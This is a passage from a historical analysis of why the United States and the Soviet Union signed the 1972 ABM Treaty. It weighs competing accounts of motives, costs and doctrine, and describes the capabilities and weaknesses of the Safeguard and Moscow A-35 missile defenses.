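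Gray said explicitly that arms control could succeed without a common strategic doctrine. He thought the talks of the 1970s had too narrow a base of common interests, while Van Cleave's complaint was about mistaken assumptions. The two complaints are compatible. American negotiators may have misread Soviet motives and still found a limit that both governments preferred to no limit. The scholar David Yost, whom Greenburg quotes, similarly described the Soviets as seizing on an American proposal whose consequences might come close to what they wanted.

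Later writers at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group that favors strong nuclear forces and missile defense, cited the episode to dispute McNamara's account of arms races. Keith Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, objected to the claim that American restraint leads others to show restraint. At the same symposium, his colleague David Trachtenberg said that the greatest increase in Soviet offensive nuclear capability came after the ABM Treaty.

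The Soviet missiles that entered service in the mid-1970s are a fair objection to anyone who promised in 1972 that the treaty would end the offensive race, but they are less direct evidence about why Moscow signed. A large missile takes years to design and test, so these were already being designed before Nixon and Brezhnev met in Moscow. The treaty may have made them easier to pay for or more attractive to build, but it can't have started the program.

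### What the Americans had and the Soviets lacked

Safeguard had three main parts, according to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*. A perimeter acquisition radar detected an incoming warhead several thousand miles away and predicted its path. A missile site radar then took over the tracking and guided the interceptors. The third part, the computers, had perhaps 10 to 20 minutes to tell warheads from decoys, predict each warhead's path, assign an interceptor to it and time the detonation.

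The interceptors came in two types. Spartan had a range of several hundred kilometers and a warhead of more than a megaton, so it could destroy a target above the atmosphere even if it missed by a good distance. Sprint had a range of about 40 kilometers, a warhead of a few kilotons and very high acceleration. Operators could hold it until air resistance had stripped away chaff and light decoys, then fire at what was left. A system with only long-range interceptors must distinguish warheads from decoys in space, where a balloon and a warhead follow the same path.

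The Soviet defense of Moscow, the A-35, had 64 launchers for Galosh, a long-range interceptor that did roughly the job of Spartan, but it had no equivalent of Sprint. Its engagement radars used large dishes that turned mechanically, whereas Safeguard's steered their beams electronically and could follow many objects at once. The Soviet Union also trailed the United States in computing, which mattered a great deal in a system that had to sort hundreds of objects in a few minutes. The A-35 also had faults of its own, which its makers knew better than anyone in Washington.

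The Moscow system thus resembled Nike-Zeus, the ABM system that the US Army developed in the late 1950s. President Dwight Eisenhower refused to put Nike-Zeus into production because it could handle only a few warheads arriving at a low rate. Its successor, Nike-X, introduced the electronically steered radars and the fast short-range interceptor that Safeguard later used. Gray does not show how he reached his figure of nearly a decade, but it is about right for the gap between the designs.

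A lead in components did not mean that Safeguard would have worked. Many American scientists argued that it would fail against a serious attack, for reasons explained in the National Academies chapter. The system depended on a few large radars that a nearby nuclear explosion could wreck. High-altitude explosions, including those of Safeguard's own Spartan interceptors, could also blind the radars for a time, and an attacker could exhaust the interceptors with extra warheads. If Soviet engineers had reached the same conclusion, Moscow had little reason to make concessions for a treaty against Safeguard.

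Gray replied that Soviet planners were probably much less confident of penetrating Safeguard than scientists at MIT and Caltech were. He cites no Soviet source for this. Still, military planners are usually cautious about an untested enemy system, as the Pentagon had been about the Moscow defense. A Soviet planner also had to allow for an expanded and improved Safeguard, because his own missiles would still have to be in use by then.

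American superiority can't be the whole explanation, because the Americans also led in MIRVs and Moscow showed little interest in their proposal to ban those. The proposal required on-site inspection, which the Soviets had long refused, so they may have been objecting to the inspections rather than to the ban. But holders of the competitive view have a better answer, which is that Moscow expected to stay behind in missile defense but not in MIRVs. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could lift far more weight, so once Soviet engineers had learned to build MIRVs, they could expect to put more warheads on each missile than the Americans could. They could expect no such advantage in the radars and computers that missile defense required.

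### Did Soviet interest follow the American program?

If the American program frightened Moscow into a treaty, Soviet interest in limits should have grown as the program advanced, and broadly it did. Greenburg reports that Moscow rejected a 1964 American proposal to explore a freeze on offensive and defensive missiles, and that a secret approach about ABM systems in December 1965 had little success. At that time, the American system was still only a development project.

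In January 1967 Johnson asked for intensive development of Nike-X, but said he would not act on deployment if Moscow would negotiate. In March Kosygin agreed to talks if they also covered offensive missiles, but he named no date, and at Glassboro in June he was still arguing for missile defense. In September McNamara announced Sentinel, the light nationwide system that preceded Safeguard. About nine months later Moscow said it was ready to proceed with talks. The Senate approved the first phase of Safeguard in August 1969, and in October the two governments agreed to open SALT the following month. By the end of 1970 the Soviets wanted a treaty on ABM systems alone.

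Soviet moves toward limits therefore tended to follow American moves toward deployment. The Nixon administration had told Congress that funding Safeguard would induce Moscow to negotiate, although it would no doubt have made this argument whatever it believed about Soviet thinking.

But several other things changed at about the same time. Late in 1967 the United States also announced that it would put MIRVs on its missiles, which made the defense of Moscow less useful whether or not the United States had a defense of its own. The Soviet Union was also catching up in offensive missiles. Greenburg suggests that it had refused the 1964 proposal because a freeze would have locked it into an inferior position, and by 1969 that objection was much weaker. This explains why the Soviet Union was willing to discuss offensive forces, but it explains less well why it wanted to limit defenses strictly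 and first.

Yost offers another explanation, that Moscow wanted a defense partly against a future West German nuclear force. West Germany's signature of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made such a force less likely. But West Germany did not sign until 28 November 1969, eleven days after SALT opened and more than a year after Moscow had agreed to talk. The signature could have made it easier for Moscow to accept low limits in 1970, but it less easily explains the change in 1968, unless Soviet leaders were already confident that West Germany would sign.

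The best way to separate these explanations is to look at Soviet behavior when the American program was in trouble. Public protests against nuclear-armed interceptors near American cities grew after the Sentinel decision, and in February 1969 the new Nixon administration halted deployment for a month to review it. Safeguard then passed the Senate by a single vote. In these months Moscow could hope that Congress would abolish the American system without any Soviet concessions, yet Soviet interest in talks did not weaken, as it should have if it had depended closely on the program's prospects. The Soviets tried to revive the talks after their invasion of Czechoslovakia had led Johnson to postpone them, and they renewed the offer to Nixon early in 1969.

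Supporters of the competitive view can reasonably reply that a treaty was safer for Moscow than relying on a Senate majority that might change at the next election. But then the view can explain Soviet interest both when the American program was strong and when it was weak, so the timing of that interest is little evidence for it.

### What a nationwide defense would have cost

Many Americans thought Moscow wanted a limit because it could not afford an arms race. In June 1969, according to Greenburg, Kissinger told Nixon that Soviet leaders faced "very real economic problems" and would be more interested in slowing the competition. The writers who stressed Soviet competitiveness disagreed. Van Cleave told the Senate Committee on Government Operations that analysts had inferred Soviet restraint partly from perceived Soviet economic difficulties, an inference he regarded as mirror-imaging.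 Gray denied that the Soviet Union wanted to reduce its defense burden at all.

Estimates of Soviet defense spending are too rough to settle this dispute. The Soviet government published a single figure for defense that nobody outside the country believed. The CIA counted the weapons it could see, estimated what they would have cost to make in the United States, and used that as one basis for comparing the two countries. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defense, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, because it had concluded that Soviet factories were much less efficient than it had assumed and that the same weapons therefore took more of the country's resources.

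The most widely quoted figure for Soviet spending on strategic defense came later, in 1986, when Robert Gates, then deputy director of central intelligence, put it at nearly $150 billion over the previous ten years, almost 15 times the American amount. Gates was defending President Ronald Reagan's missile-defense program, and a large Soviet effort helped his case. More importantly, his total included air defense, by far the largest Soviet program, and civil defense as well as interceptors against missiles, so it is a poor measure of what the ABM Treaty saved.

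American plans give a better idea of what a nationwide system would have added. In his San Francisco speech, McNamara put the cost of a heavy ABM system at $40 billion, about eight times the expected cost of Sentinel. A system on that scale would have been a much greater burden for the Soviet Union than for the United States, since the CIA estimated that the Soviet economy was roughly half the size of the American one. American intelligence reportedly expected the Soviets to deploy 8,000 to 10,000 ABM launchers by 1980 without a treaty. That forecast is hard to reconcile with Van Cleave's view that the Soviets could not deploy a nationwide system by 1977, and it was probably an upper limit on what they might have attempted. But even a fraction of that number would have far exceeded the 64 launchers around Moscow.

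Whether such a system was worth building depended on how cheaply the Americans could defeat it. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends on more warheads. To use invented prices, suppose an interceptor costs $10 million, including its share of the radars and computers, and the defender fires two at each warhead. Each warhead the attacker adds then costs the defender $20 million.

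| How the attacker adds warheads | Attacker's cost per added warhead | Defender's cost per added warhead | Ratio, defender to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MIRV: a new missile with one warhead, for $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | 1 to 1 |
| After MIRV: a new missile with three warheads, for $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | 2 to 1 |
| After MIRV: two more warheads on an existing missile, for $10 million | $5 million | $20 million | 4 to 1 |

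Before MIRV, the attacker has to buy a missile and silo for each new warhead, and at these prices the defender can keep up. MIRV lets the attacker add 200 warheads by converting 100 existing missiles for $1 billion. The defender then needs 400 more interceptors, two for each added warhead, at a cost of $4 billion. Even then, if each interceptor succeeds 70 percent of the time and one failure does not make the next more likely, both will miss about 9 percent of the time, and 18 of the 200 added warheads will arrive.

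The ratio gets worse when the defender has to protect many cities with short-range interceptors. If there are ten cities, an attacker who spends $100 million on 20 more warheads can aim them all at any one city. The defender doesn't know which, so he must add 40 interceptors at each, again for $4 billion. He spends $40 for every dollar the attacker spends.

Defending silos is different, because the defender doesn't need to save them all. Suppose an attacker sends one warhead at each of 100 silos, and the defender secretly chooses 20 silos and protects each with two interceptors. Assume for simplicity that each pair always stops one warhead. To destroy every silo, the attacker must send a second warhead at all 100, because he can't tell which 20 have interceptors. At $5 million each, the extra warheads cost him $500 million, while the 40 interceptors cost the defender $400 million. The defender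 now has the advantage, at the same prices that put him at a disadvantage when he was defending cities.

This helps to explain why the treaty might have appealed to Moscow. The United States could have added MIRV warheads for much less than the Soviet Union would have spent on a nationwide defense to stop them, while an American defense of silos could have forced the Soviets to use many more warheads in a counterforce attack. By restricting both, the treaty saved the Soviet Union from spending heavily on a weak defense and kept the United States from building one that might have been worth the money. Safeguard was poorly suited to defending silos because an attacker could aim at its radars instead. But the Americans were working on defenses better designed for the task, and Van Cleave complained that the 100 interceptors the treaty allowed at a silo site were too few to matter.

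The saved money could also go into offensive missiles. In the example, the $4 billion that a defender would have spent on 400 interceptors buys 133 new missiles at $30 million each, carrying about 400 warheads. If the other side has also given up its interceptors, every working warhead will get through. A treaty can therefore make offensive missiles easier to afford and more effective. Payne, citing General Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet participant in arms control, says Moscow used the resources it saved this way.

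Spending estimates support this only in part. The CIA estimated that Soviet spending on intercontinental attack forces peaked in 1974, two years after the treaty, and had fallen by nearly a third by the late 1980s. The peak is consistent with a burst of investment in new missiles, but the long decline suggests that the treaty did not permanently shift money from defense to offense.

Fear of an expensive race is also closer to McNamara's doctrine than writers who favor the competitive view usually admit. A Soviet leader who made the calculation above would have accepted the arms-race half of the American argument, even if he signed only because he expected his own country to lose more from the race.

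### Why air defense continued

The main objection to the cost motive is that Moscow kept spending heavily on defense against aircraft. In the 1950s the United States had built a nationwide air defense of interceptor planes, missiles and a large radar network. Soviet ICBMs could destroy it before the bombers came, so continuing without a defense against missiles seemed futile. The Americans stopped the buildup in the early 1960s and later dismantled most of the system. The Soviet Union faced the same problem but kept building. By the 1980s it had more than 10,000 interceptor missiles in its air-defense batteries and was still replacing old types with new ones, although American commanders were confident that their bombers could get through. The National Academies chapter calls this "something of a puzzle".

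Soviet air defense cost far more than the missile defense system around Moscow, so a government simply trying to save money would have started there. This objection succeeds against Kissinger's version of the cost motive, in which economic trouble pushed Soviet leaders toward restraint in general, but it is much weaker against the view that they wanted to avoid one particular race. Bombers are slow compared with warheads, and a battery that shoots down a tenth of them is useful in a long war. Soviet air defenses also had uses besides stopping an American nuclear attack. They guarded against aircraft based in Europe and China, and in 1960 they had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals. The Americans also weren't offering to limit bombers in exchange for limits on air defense, so Moscow would have been disarming alone.

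Habit probably mattered too. The Soviet air-defense troops were a separate military service with their own commander, schools and suppliers. Gray describes the Soviet military establishment as following its five-year plans and responding slowly to individual American programs. If so, Soviet air defense may have continued mainly because nobody with enough power wanted to stop it. That is a reasonable solution to the puzzle, but it somewhat weakens Gray's own account of the treaty, because the more Soviet programs ran on inertia, the less safely we can infer that Moscow limited interceptors as part of a deliberate competitive plan.

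Soviet air defense counts at least as heavily against the idea that Moscow had accepted vulnerability as desirable. A government that saw vulnerability this way would have had no reason to spend so much trying to stop American bombers, which were part of the retaliatory force meant to keep both sides cautious.

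## The view that Washington did not hold the doctrine either

Even if Soviet leaders had come to believe that missile defenses feed arms races, the two governments shared that doctrine only if the Americans believed it too. People who debate the treaty often assume they did, because McNamara had explained the reasoning so clearly. But McNamara left office in 1968, and several historians doubt that Nixon's White House agreed with him.

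In the older view, as Cameron describes it in *Negotiating Primacy*, American policymakers took the idea of strategic stability from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin and built arms control around it. Cameron contrasts this with work by John Maurer and Brendan Green, who find that Washington used the talks of the 1970s to limit Soviet advantages, especially in numbers, while leaving American high technology unconstrained. Castillo (2021), reviewing Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), places it within a wider challenge to the theory that mutual assured destruction makes great powers behave more calmly. Maurer (2022), in *Competitive arms control*, argues that American leaders wanted the talks largely to steer the competition toward areas where the United States was ahead.

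Cameron argues differently in his own book on missile defense, *The Double Game*. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Demise of America's First Missile Defense System* (2018), the book argues that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon could not reconcile their private convictions about the arms race with what the public demanded, and hid those convictions behind strategic language. If Cameron is right, Kissinger's account of the treaty to Congress in June 1972 does not reliably explain why Nixon signed it.

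The treaty's fit with the theory is also weak evidence that Washington held the doctrine. Cameron reports that in 1985 Schelling saw the 1972 agreements as the high point of arms control as he understood it. But Schelling could have approved of the treaty even if his reasons played little part in it.

American critics argued that Soviet counterforce missiles proved Moscow had never accepted mutual vulnerability. The United States was fitting its own missiles with MIRVs at the time, and Nixon and Kissinger rejected a MIRV ban, so by the critics' test Washington had not accepted it either. But either government could have built such missiles and still believed that interceptors cause arms races. American leaders' private statements about interceptors are better evidence of what they believed.

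### What Kissinger told Nixon in May 1969

Six months before SALT opened, Kissinger (1969), in *Analysis of Strategic Arms Limitation Proposals*, gave Nixon early results from a government study of possible agreements. The agencies estimated that, without an agreement, Soviet retaliation after an American first strike in 1978 would promptly kill about a third of the American population. If both sides banned ABM systems and MIRVs, Soviet retaliatory capability would rise by more than 70 percent, enough to kill over half.

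The increase had two causes. Without MIRVs, the United States would have fewer than 4,000 weapons for attacking the Soviet Union instead of 8,000, so more Soviet missiles would survive the first strike. Without American interceptors, more of those missiles would reach their targets.

In his memorandum of 23 May, Kissinger fairly set out the position of those who believed in McNamara's doctrine. They would say that the United States was already deterred from attacking, so a stronger Soviet deterrent added no threat and was a reasonable concession for an agreement. Kissinger was not persuaded. He told Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", and he questioned whether a president would be just as resolute in a crisis regardless of the scale of Soviet retaliation.

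The agencies had also measured crisis stability. They considered the relationship unstable if one side could save more than 20 to 30 million of its own people by striking first instead of second. If both sides gave up ABM systems and MIRVs, the Americans could save only about 5 million. This option worried Kissinger's staff, although it was stable by the agencies' measure. If both kept MIRVs and 500 long-range interceptors, and limited their forces in other ways, the Americans could save about 31 million. This second option appealed to the staff even though it was unstable by the same measure, and Kissinger reported that it looked good in terms of retaliation, though Moscow might well refuse it.

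This is strong evidence that Kissinger was not applying McNamara's doctrine in the spring of 1969, but it doesn't show a settled policy. He called his judgments "very tentative" and pointed out a flaw in the study. The agencies had used older projections of Soviet forces for the case without an agreement, but had assumed that Moscow would build the most threatening force each agreement allowed, which made every agreement look worse.

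Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, quotes this memorandum to show that Kissinger wanted an agreement that preserved equality at worst and an American edge at best. The quoted line comes from an attached staff paper, where it is the first of three objectives that had already drawn officials to arms control. The other two were to save money and to make both sides less nervous about threats to their forces. The last is close to stability, so advantage was not the only aim even in this paper.

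The staff also predicted that the Soviets "should be extremely interested" in a ban on ABM systems or a very low limit. The Soviet Union had few long-range bombers, so its ability to retaliate depended on missiles, while American bombers could retaliate even if American missiles failed. A defense against missiles therefore threatened the Soviet deterrent more than the American one. The staff inferred this preference from Soviet interests alone, six months before Semenov told the Americans in Helsinki that such systems were destabilizing. Their forecast was better than the one Kissinger gave Nixon the following January, when he expected Moscow to prefer a limited defense against third countries.

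### A bargaining chip that Congress was reluctant to buy

Nixon and Kissinger knew that Safeguard worried the Soviets and, as Burr explains, saw it as a bargaining chip, a weapons program they could trade for Soviet concessions on offensive missiles. They could use it this way without holding any theory of stability, as long as they believed the Soviets disliked it.

A bargaining chip is valuable only if the opponent expects the program to go ahead without a deal, so the White House depended on Congress. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard's first phase, two sites near missile fields in North Dakota and Montana, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie. According to Maurer, leaks and public quarrels among Nixon's officials had made the vote harder to win.

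Burr attributes the opposition in Congress to worries about the arms race, distrust of the military-industrial complex and doubts about the technology. Only the first is McNamara's argument. A senator who thought Safeguard would fail could vote with one who feared it would provoke Moscow.

In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides, Wayne Smith and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, told him that Congress was highly unlikely to pay for a defense of the country's population and might abolish Safeguard. They estimated that, against the worst Soviet threat expected in 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman ICBMs than no defense. They still wanted to continue the program because it might influence the Soviet position in the talks.

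Nixon's secret recordings, which begin the next month, show how he used the program. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, examine about 100 conversations on SALT between February and May 1971. Nixon insisted that his leverage with Moscow depended on continuing Safeguard, and he pressed senators of both parties not to undercut him. He also wanted the White House to quash stories that anyone in the administration doubted the system.

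Nixon also cared a good deal about the political credit. He often mentioned how much Kennedy had gained politically from the 1963 test ban, although he and Kissinger thought that treaty had little strategic importance. As the announcement of 20 May 1971 approached, he stressed SALT's political value when talking to his political advisers and played down its strategic importance. Garrity and Mahan say that the White House also had strategic aims: to steady the nuclear balance, remove incentives for further competition, and ultimately give Soviet leaders a stake in peaceful relations. A president could want all this without thinking that American interceptors were dangerous.

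### The capital-only offer

The White House's handling of the capital-only limit is the best evidence that its positions owed little to a theory. In January 1970 Nixon asked for a review of whether to build an ABM site at Washington. Walter Slocombe of Kissinger's staff thought it would match what the Soviets already had, stop a small attack and give leaders more time to issue orders in a large one. But it would not protect the more populated areas farther north, and Congress might refuse to pay for it. Others in the government thought it would be very expensive and have little military use.

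In April the American delegation in Vienna nonetheless offered to let each side defend only its capital. The United States would then have had to give up the two missile-field sites it had just won funding for, in exchange for the right to build a site to defend Washington, which Congress had not funded.

Burr calls the origins of the offer "murky". Kissinger apparently made the choice, and Burr suggests that Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, since he and Nixon thought the Soviets wanted a somewhat larger defense. A refusal would have strengthened the case for more Safeguard sites, because the administration could have told Congress that it had tried to limit them.

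Maurer instead argues that by the fall of 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had concluded that Congress would not fund all 12 Safeguard sites soon. They therefore wanted a strict agreement that would hold the Soviets to the level Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already wanted very low limits for their own reasons, so the rival factions could support similar proposals.

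Maurer's account explains why the Pentagon would accept a low limit, but it explains less well why that limit would allow defenses only around capitals, when Congress had paid for sites at missile fields. Burr's account explains that choice better, though it is an inference, as he acknowledges. The two accounts are compatible, since Laird could have wanted a low limit while Kissinger expected this version to fail.

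The Soviet delegation responded with interest. Laird and Sonnenfeldt, who worried about a leak, thought the response was somewhat equivocal, and Sonnenfeldt expected the Soviets to abandon the position soon. In August the Soviets strongly reaffirmed it.

Nixon had apparently not given up the larger system. In June 1970 Kissinger sent him a record of a conversation with Dobrynin and noted that the Soviets defined a limited agreement as one that kept ABM systems for defense against third countries. According to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Nixon wrote "very significant! China. Phase II" beside this. He was presumably thinking of Safeguard's later phase, which was to include a defense against China. Two months earlier his delegation had offered a limit that would have ruled out such a defense.

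The Pentagon soon had regrets too. The Senate's debate that summer suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected only missile fields. Laird and Packard then pushed for an agreement allowing four American sites and one Soviet site. In March 1971 Nixon told Secretary of State William Rogers that he wanted such a proposal to bring the American position at the talks "in line with our budget requests", though he knew his negotiators thought Moscow would never accept it.

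The Soviets found the offer absurd and asked why the Americans would not keep to the capital-only limit the two sides had already largely agreed on. That summer the Americans reduced their demand to three sites against one, and then to two. In a private conversation on 30 August 1971, Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He said he had to defend them because the administration had asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on Moscow. He also said he could not understand how the Americans had come to accept the capital-only limit.

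The administration made these changes as it revised its estimates of what Congress would fund and what Moscow would concede, not because it had a new view about whether missile defenses cause wars or arms races. Congress refused to fund the capital site that the treaty allowed the United States. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the Moscow summit, lists criticisms the White House expected, including that the treaty left the country with a "useless Washington defense that no one wants".

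### Three purposes in one government

Maurer explains how a divided administration could still agree on a treaty. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a different belief about what causes war.

People who seek *disarmament* blame the interests and habits of thought that push governments toward war, especially the military-industrial complex. They value a treaty as a step toward dismantling those interests, even if it limits only a few weapons. People who seek *stability* blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first, and want permanent limits on those weapons for both sides. People who seek *advantage* think that some states are more dangerous than others. They want agreements that favor the less dangerous side, and are willing to abandon an agreement once it no longer does.

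Rogers and Gerard Smith, the head of both the arms-control agency and the SALT delegation, wanted stability and tried to stop ABM deployment on both sides. Laird and Packard wanted an advantage over the Soviets. They thought that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defense than anything the Soviets could build, but that Congress would not pay for it yet. A treaty would stop the Soviets from deploying more interceptors in the meantime. In Maurer's account, the factions could support the same text because Smith's side got limits at once and Laird's side kept the chance to develop a better system and deploy it later.

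Laird's side also won terms that Smith's did not want. Smith favored a complete ban, which would have been easier to verify because any test of an ABM component would have violated it. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of undetected Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. Officials who shared their aims insisted on an explicit right to withdraw, which Smith's side and the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary.

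Maurer says that supporters of disarmament adopted the treaty in the 1980s, arguing that limits on defenses would make deep cuts in offensive weapons possible. Burr's account of Congress suggests that a similar aim existed earlier, since distrust of the military-industrial complex was already weakening support for Safeguard in 1969.

Maurer goes further and calls the American withdrawal from the treaty the "natural culmination" of its founding principles. This overstates the continuity. Laird and Packard did hope that the United States would someday deploy better defenses, but by 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Washington was worried about small missile forces in other countries. The withdrawal shows that the treaty was compatible with the advantage view. It is much weaker evidence of what Nixon intended in 1972, and Maurer himself describes Kissinger as ambivalent in 1969, wanting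 both a steadier arms race and an American edge.

### The officials who believed it

The main objection to these historians' view is that the White House was only part of the American government. Many of the day-to-day negotiators held the doctrine. Smith wanted to ban ABM systems outright, though Nixon forbade him to propose this in the later rounds. In January 1972 Ronald Spiers, who directed political-military affairs at the State Department, ranked a complete ban first among five possible settlements. Harold Brown also preferred a complete ban.

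These officials had considerable influence over the text. Burr stresses that the delegation negotiated the treaty article by article, and that Kissinger's occasional secret exchanges with Dobrynin could not have replaced that work. Raymond Garthoff, the delegation's executive secretary, helped settle the number of sites. In April 1972, on a flight back to Helsinki from a skiing trip in Lapland, he told two Soviet colleagues that, in his personal view, each side might have one site at its capital and one at a missile field. The Soviets treated this as an official American initiative. When Kissinger visited Moscow secretly a few days later, planning to hold out for a slight American advantage, Brezhnev presented the idea to him as a reflection of the Americans' own proposal. Kissinger was irritated but accepted it. Laird had already suggested something similar, so those who believed in seeking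 an advantage could accept it too.

Smith also thought the Soviets had come to share his view. They proposed the ban on nationwide defense on 30 November 1971, and two days later the delegation warned in a cable that Moscow might be trying to deflect American proposals on radars and future technologies. But on 8 December Smith wrote to Kissinger that the same proposal was "evidence" that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence". Kissinger, however, had told Nixon in 1969 that an ABM ban would probably hurt the United States.

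The objection is therefore partly right. The doctrine mattered in Washington because its supporters wrote much of the treaty, and others in Congress helped make a large American system impossible. Without them, Nixon might well have built more of Safeguard and traded less of it away. But their influence does not show that Nixon or Kissinger agreed with them, and those two decided what the delegation could sign. At most, some Soviet officials shared a doctrine with American officials who were not in charge.

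### What each view predicts

Even if Nixon did not believe the doctrine, Moscow could have, or both governments could have acted mainly from interest. In the table below, most of the third view's predictions therefore concern American conduct. Its predictions about Moscow assume that the Soviet government was as divided as the American one.

| Matter | Moscow came to share the doctrine | Moscow signed to avoid a race it expected to lose | Washington did not hold the doctrine either |
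|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the A-35's limits | Officials may have known them, but would have wanted a limit even if the system had worked well. | Leaders knew the system was weak before they agreed to a limit, and this weighed heavily with them. | No firm prediction about Moscow. In Washington, doubts about Safeguard mattered mainly because they affected Congress. |
| Private Soviet reasoning | Papers written for Soviet readers argue that defenses on either side, including their own, feed the arms race or make war more likely. | Such papers discuss cost, the American lead and the threat from Safeguard. | Reasons differ between diplomats, officers and weapons designers, as they did between American agencies. |
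| Conduct after 1972 | Moscow keeps to the limit even where cheating would be hard to detect, and does not prepare a nationwide defense. | Moscow keeps to the limit while it is behind, continues research and spends more on offensive missiles. | Both governments continue research and use whatever freedom the text leaves them. |
| Behavior when defense technology improves | A government that could now build a good defense still wants the limit. | Moscow defends the limit if the Americans gain more from the new technology, and loses interest if it gains more itself. | Washington tries to loosen or leave the treaty once supporters of missile defense have the votes and a system they trust. |

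## How well the Moscow missile defense worked and what its makers knew

If Moscow signed the treaty to avoid losing a race, Soviet leaders must have known before 1972 how weak their A-35 system was. The system was certainly weak, but it is harder to establish when they knew this, because the documents from the time are mostly American and the fullest Soviet account comes from an engineer defending his former chief.

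### From one interception to the defense of a city

On 4 March 1961, Soviet engineers at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan became the first to destroy a ballistic missile's warhead in flight. The experimental System A guided a V-1000 interceptor close to the warhead of an R-12 intermediate-range missile. According to O'Connor (2009), in *Russian/Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the interceptor carried a conventional charge packed with 16,000 tungsten-carbide balls. Tigay (2012), in *Pravda told the truth*, a thesis on Soviet press coverage, mistakenly calls the interception "hit-to-kill", which means that the interceptor strikes the target directly. He also writes that the test convinced Soviet leaders to expand the program, which is plausible, since construction around Moscow began the following year.

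In *Исповедь Главного конструктора* ("Confession of the Chief Designer"), Malashevich interviewed Nikolai Ostapenko, a deputy to Grigory Kisunko, the designer of both System A and the A-35. Ostapenko was proud of the test, but the details he gave show how narrow the achievement was. The fragments could destroy the target only if the engineers guided the interceptor to within 50 to 75 meters of it. They did not trust a single radar to be that accurate, so they triangulated with three radars in different places. Eleven earlier launches had failed because a component broke down, and it was not always the same one.

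A mass attack would have been different in almost every respect. The crew at Sary Shagan were waiting for one missile fired by their own side. An American attacker would choose the time and send many warheads at once, possibly with decoys. The warheads would arrive faster than an R-12 and from several directions, and the Soviet Union could hardly assign three precision radars to each one.

The designers dealt with part of this problem by giving the A-35's interceptor a nuclear charge, so that it could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target. Ostapenko says that tests in 1961 confirmed that a single radar could guide it accurately enough. But every successful interception would set off a nuclear explosion within view of the system's own radars.

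### How the A-35 was meant to work

American analysts described the system in *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, a National Intelligence Estimate of late 1967. They thought large early-warning radars near the Soviet border, which NATO called Hen House, would detect an attack first. Ostapenko denies this and says the early-warning network was a separate system and that the A-35 relied on its own long-range radars, the Dunay series.

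One of these radars, known to NATO as Dog House, stood about 65 kilometers southwest of Moscow. It would detect incoming objects, track them and try to sort them. A central command post would compute their paths and pass targets to the firing complexes around the capital. Each complex had one radar to follow the target, two to guide interceptors, and eight launchers. After launch, the system would use radio commands to steer the Galosh interceptor and detonate it above the atmosphere.

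O'Connor puts the Galosh's nuclear charge at one megaton. There is almost no air to carry a blast wave at the altitude where it would explode, so radiation would have to do the damage. In 1967 the Americans were unsure how far that radiation would reach. They thought a Galosh might disable a warhead 45 to 185 kilometers away with one type of charge, but only 9 to 19 kilometers away with another.

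The main sources count the sites differently but agree on 64 launchers. O'Connor lists four completed sites with 16 launchers each, and Ostapenko lists eight complexes with eight each, because each site held two complexes. The sources disagree more about when the launchers were ready. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) lists all 64 as complete by 1969–70. Ostapenko says the military accepted the first three complexes in December 1971 and the full system two years later. Both may be right, since a launcher can look finished long before it passes its acceptance tests. By Ostapenko's dates, only 24 launchers were in service when Brezhnev signed the treaty.

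### Four ways to defeat it

The Soviet defense ministry set the requirement for the A-35 in 1959. According to Ostapenko, the system had to stop eight missiles, each of which would appear on radar as two objects, the warhead and the spent rocket body. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives a similar figure, six to eight, and calls a defense of that size plausible for 1959 but essentially useless by the 1970s. An attacker could defeat the system in at least four ways.

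The first was *blackout*. A nuclear explosion at high altitude strips electrons from the air, and the electrified region absorbs and bends radar waves, so radars may be unable to detect objects behind it. An attacker could set off one warhead early to hide the rest, and the Galosh's own explosions could have the same effect. The American analysts of 1967 thought the system's ability to cope with such early bursts was "probably not high".

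In 1961 and 1962, in a test series called Operation K, Soviet engineers observed how five nuclear explosions at altitudes of 80 to 300 kilometers affected System A. O'Connor reports that the system kept working. This is only modest evidence that the A-35 would have done the same, because it used different radars and might have faced dozens of explosions within minutes.

An attacker could also destroy the radars, since the Americans saw no sign that any part of the system could withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. By early 1968, American planners had assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles and some submarine-launched Polaris missiles to strike Soviet missile defenses, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). The targets probably included the radars and interceptors around Moscow. They also included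 an air-defense system that some American officers suspected of having an ABM role.

The system was also weak against attacks from some directions. The northern Hen House radars faced the Arctic, where American ICBMs would come from, but Polaris submarines could fire from other seas, and the radars could not see missiles approaching from behind. Dog House also left part of the submarine threat uncovered in 1967, while builders were still working on its southeastern side. If Ostapenko is right that the A-35 did not use Hen House, the Americans misunderstood part of this gap. But some gap existed and lasted, since Soviet officials later acknowledged that even the upgraded system worked only in "some directions".

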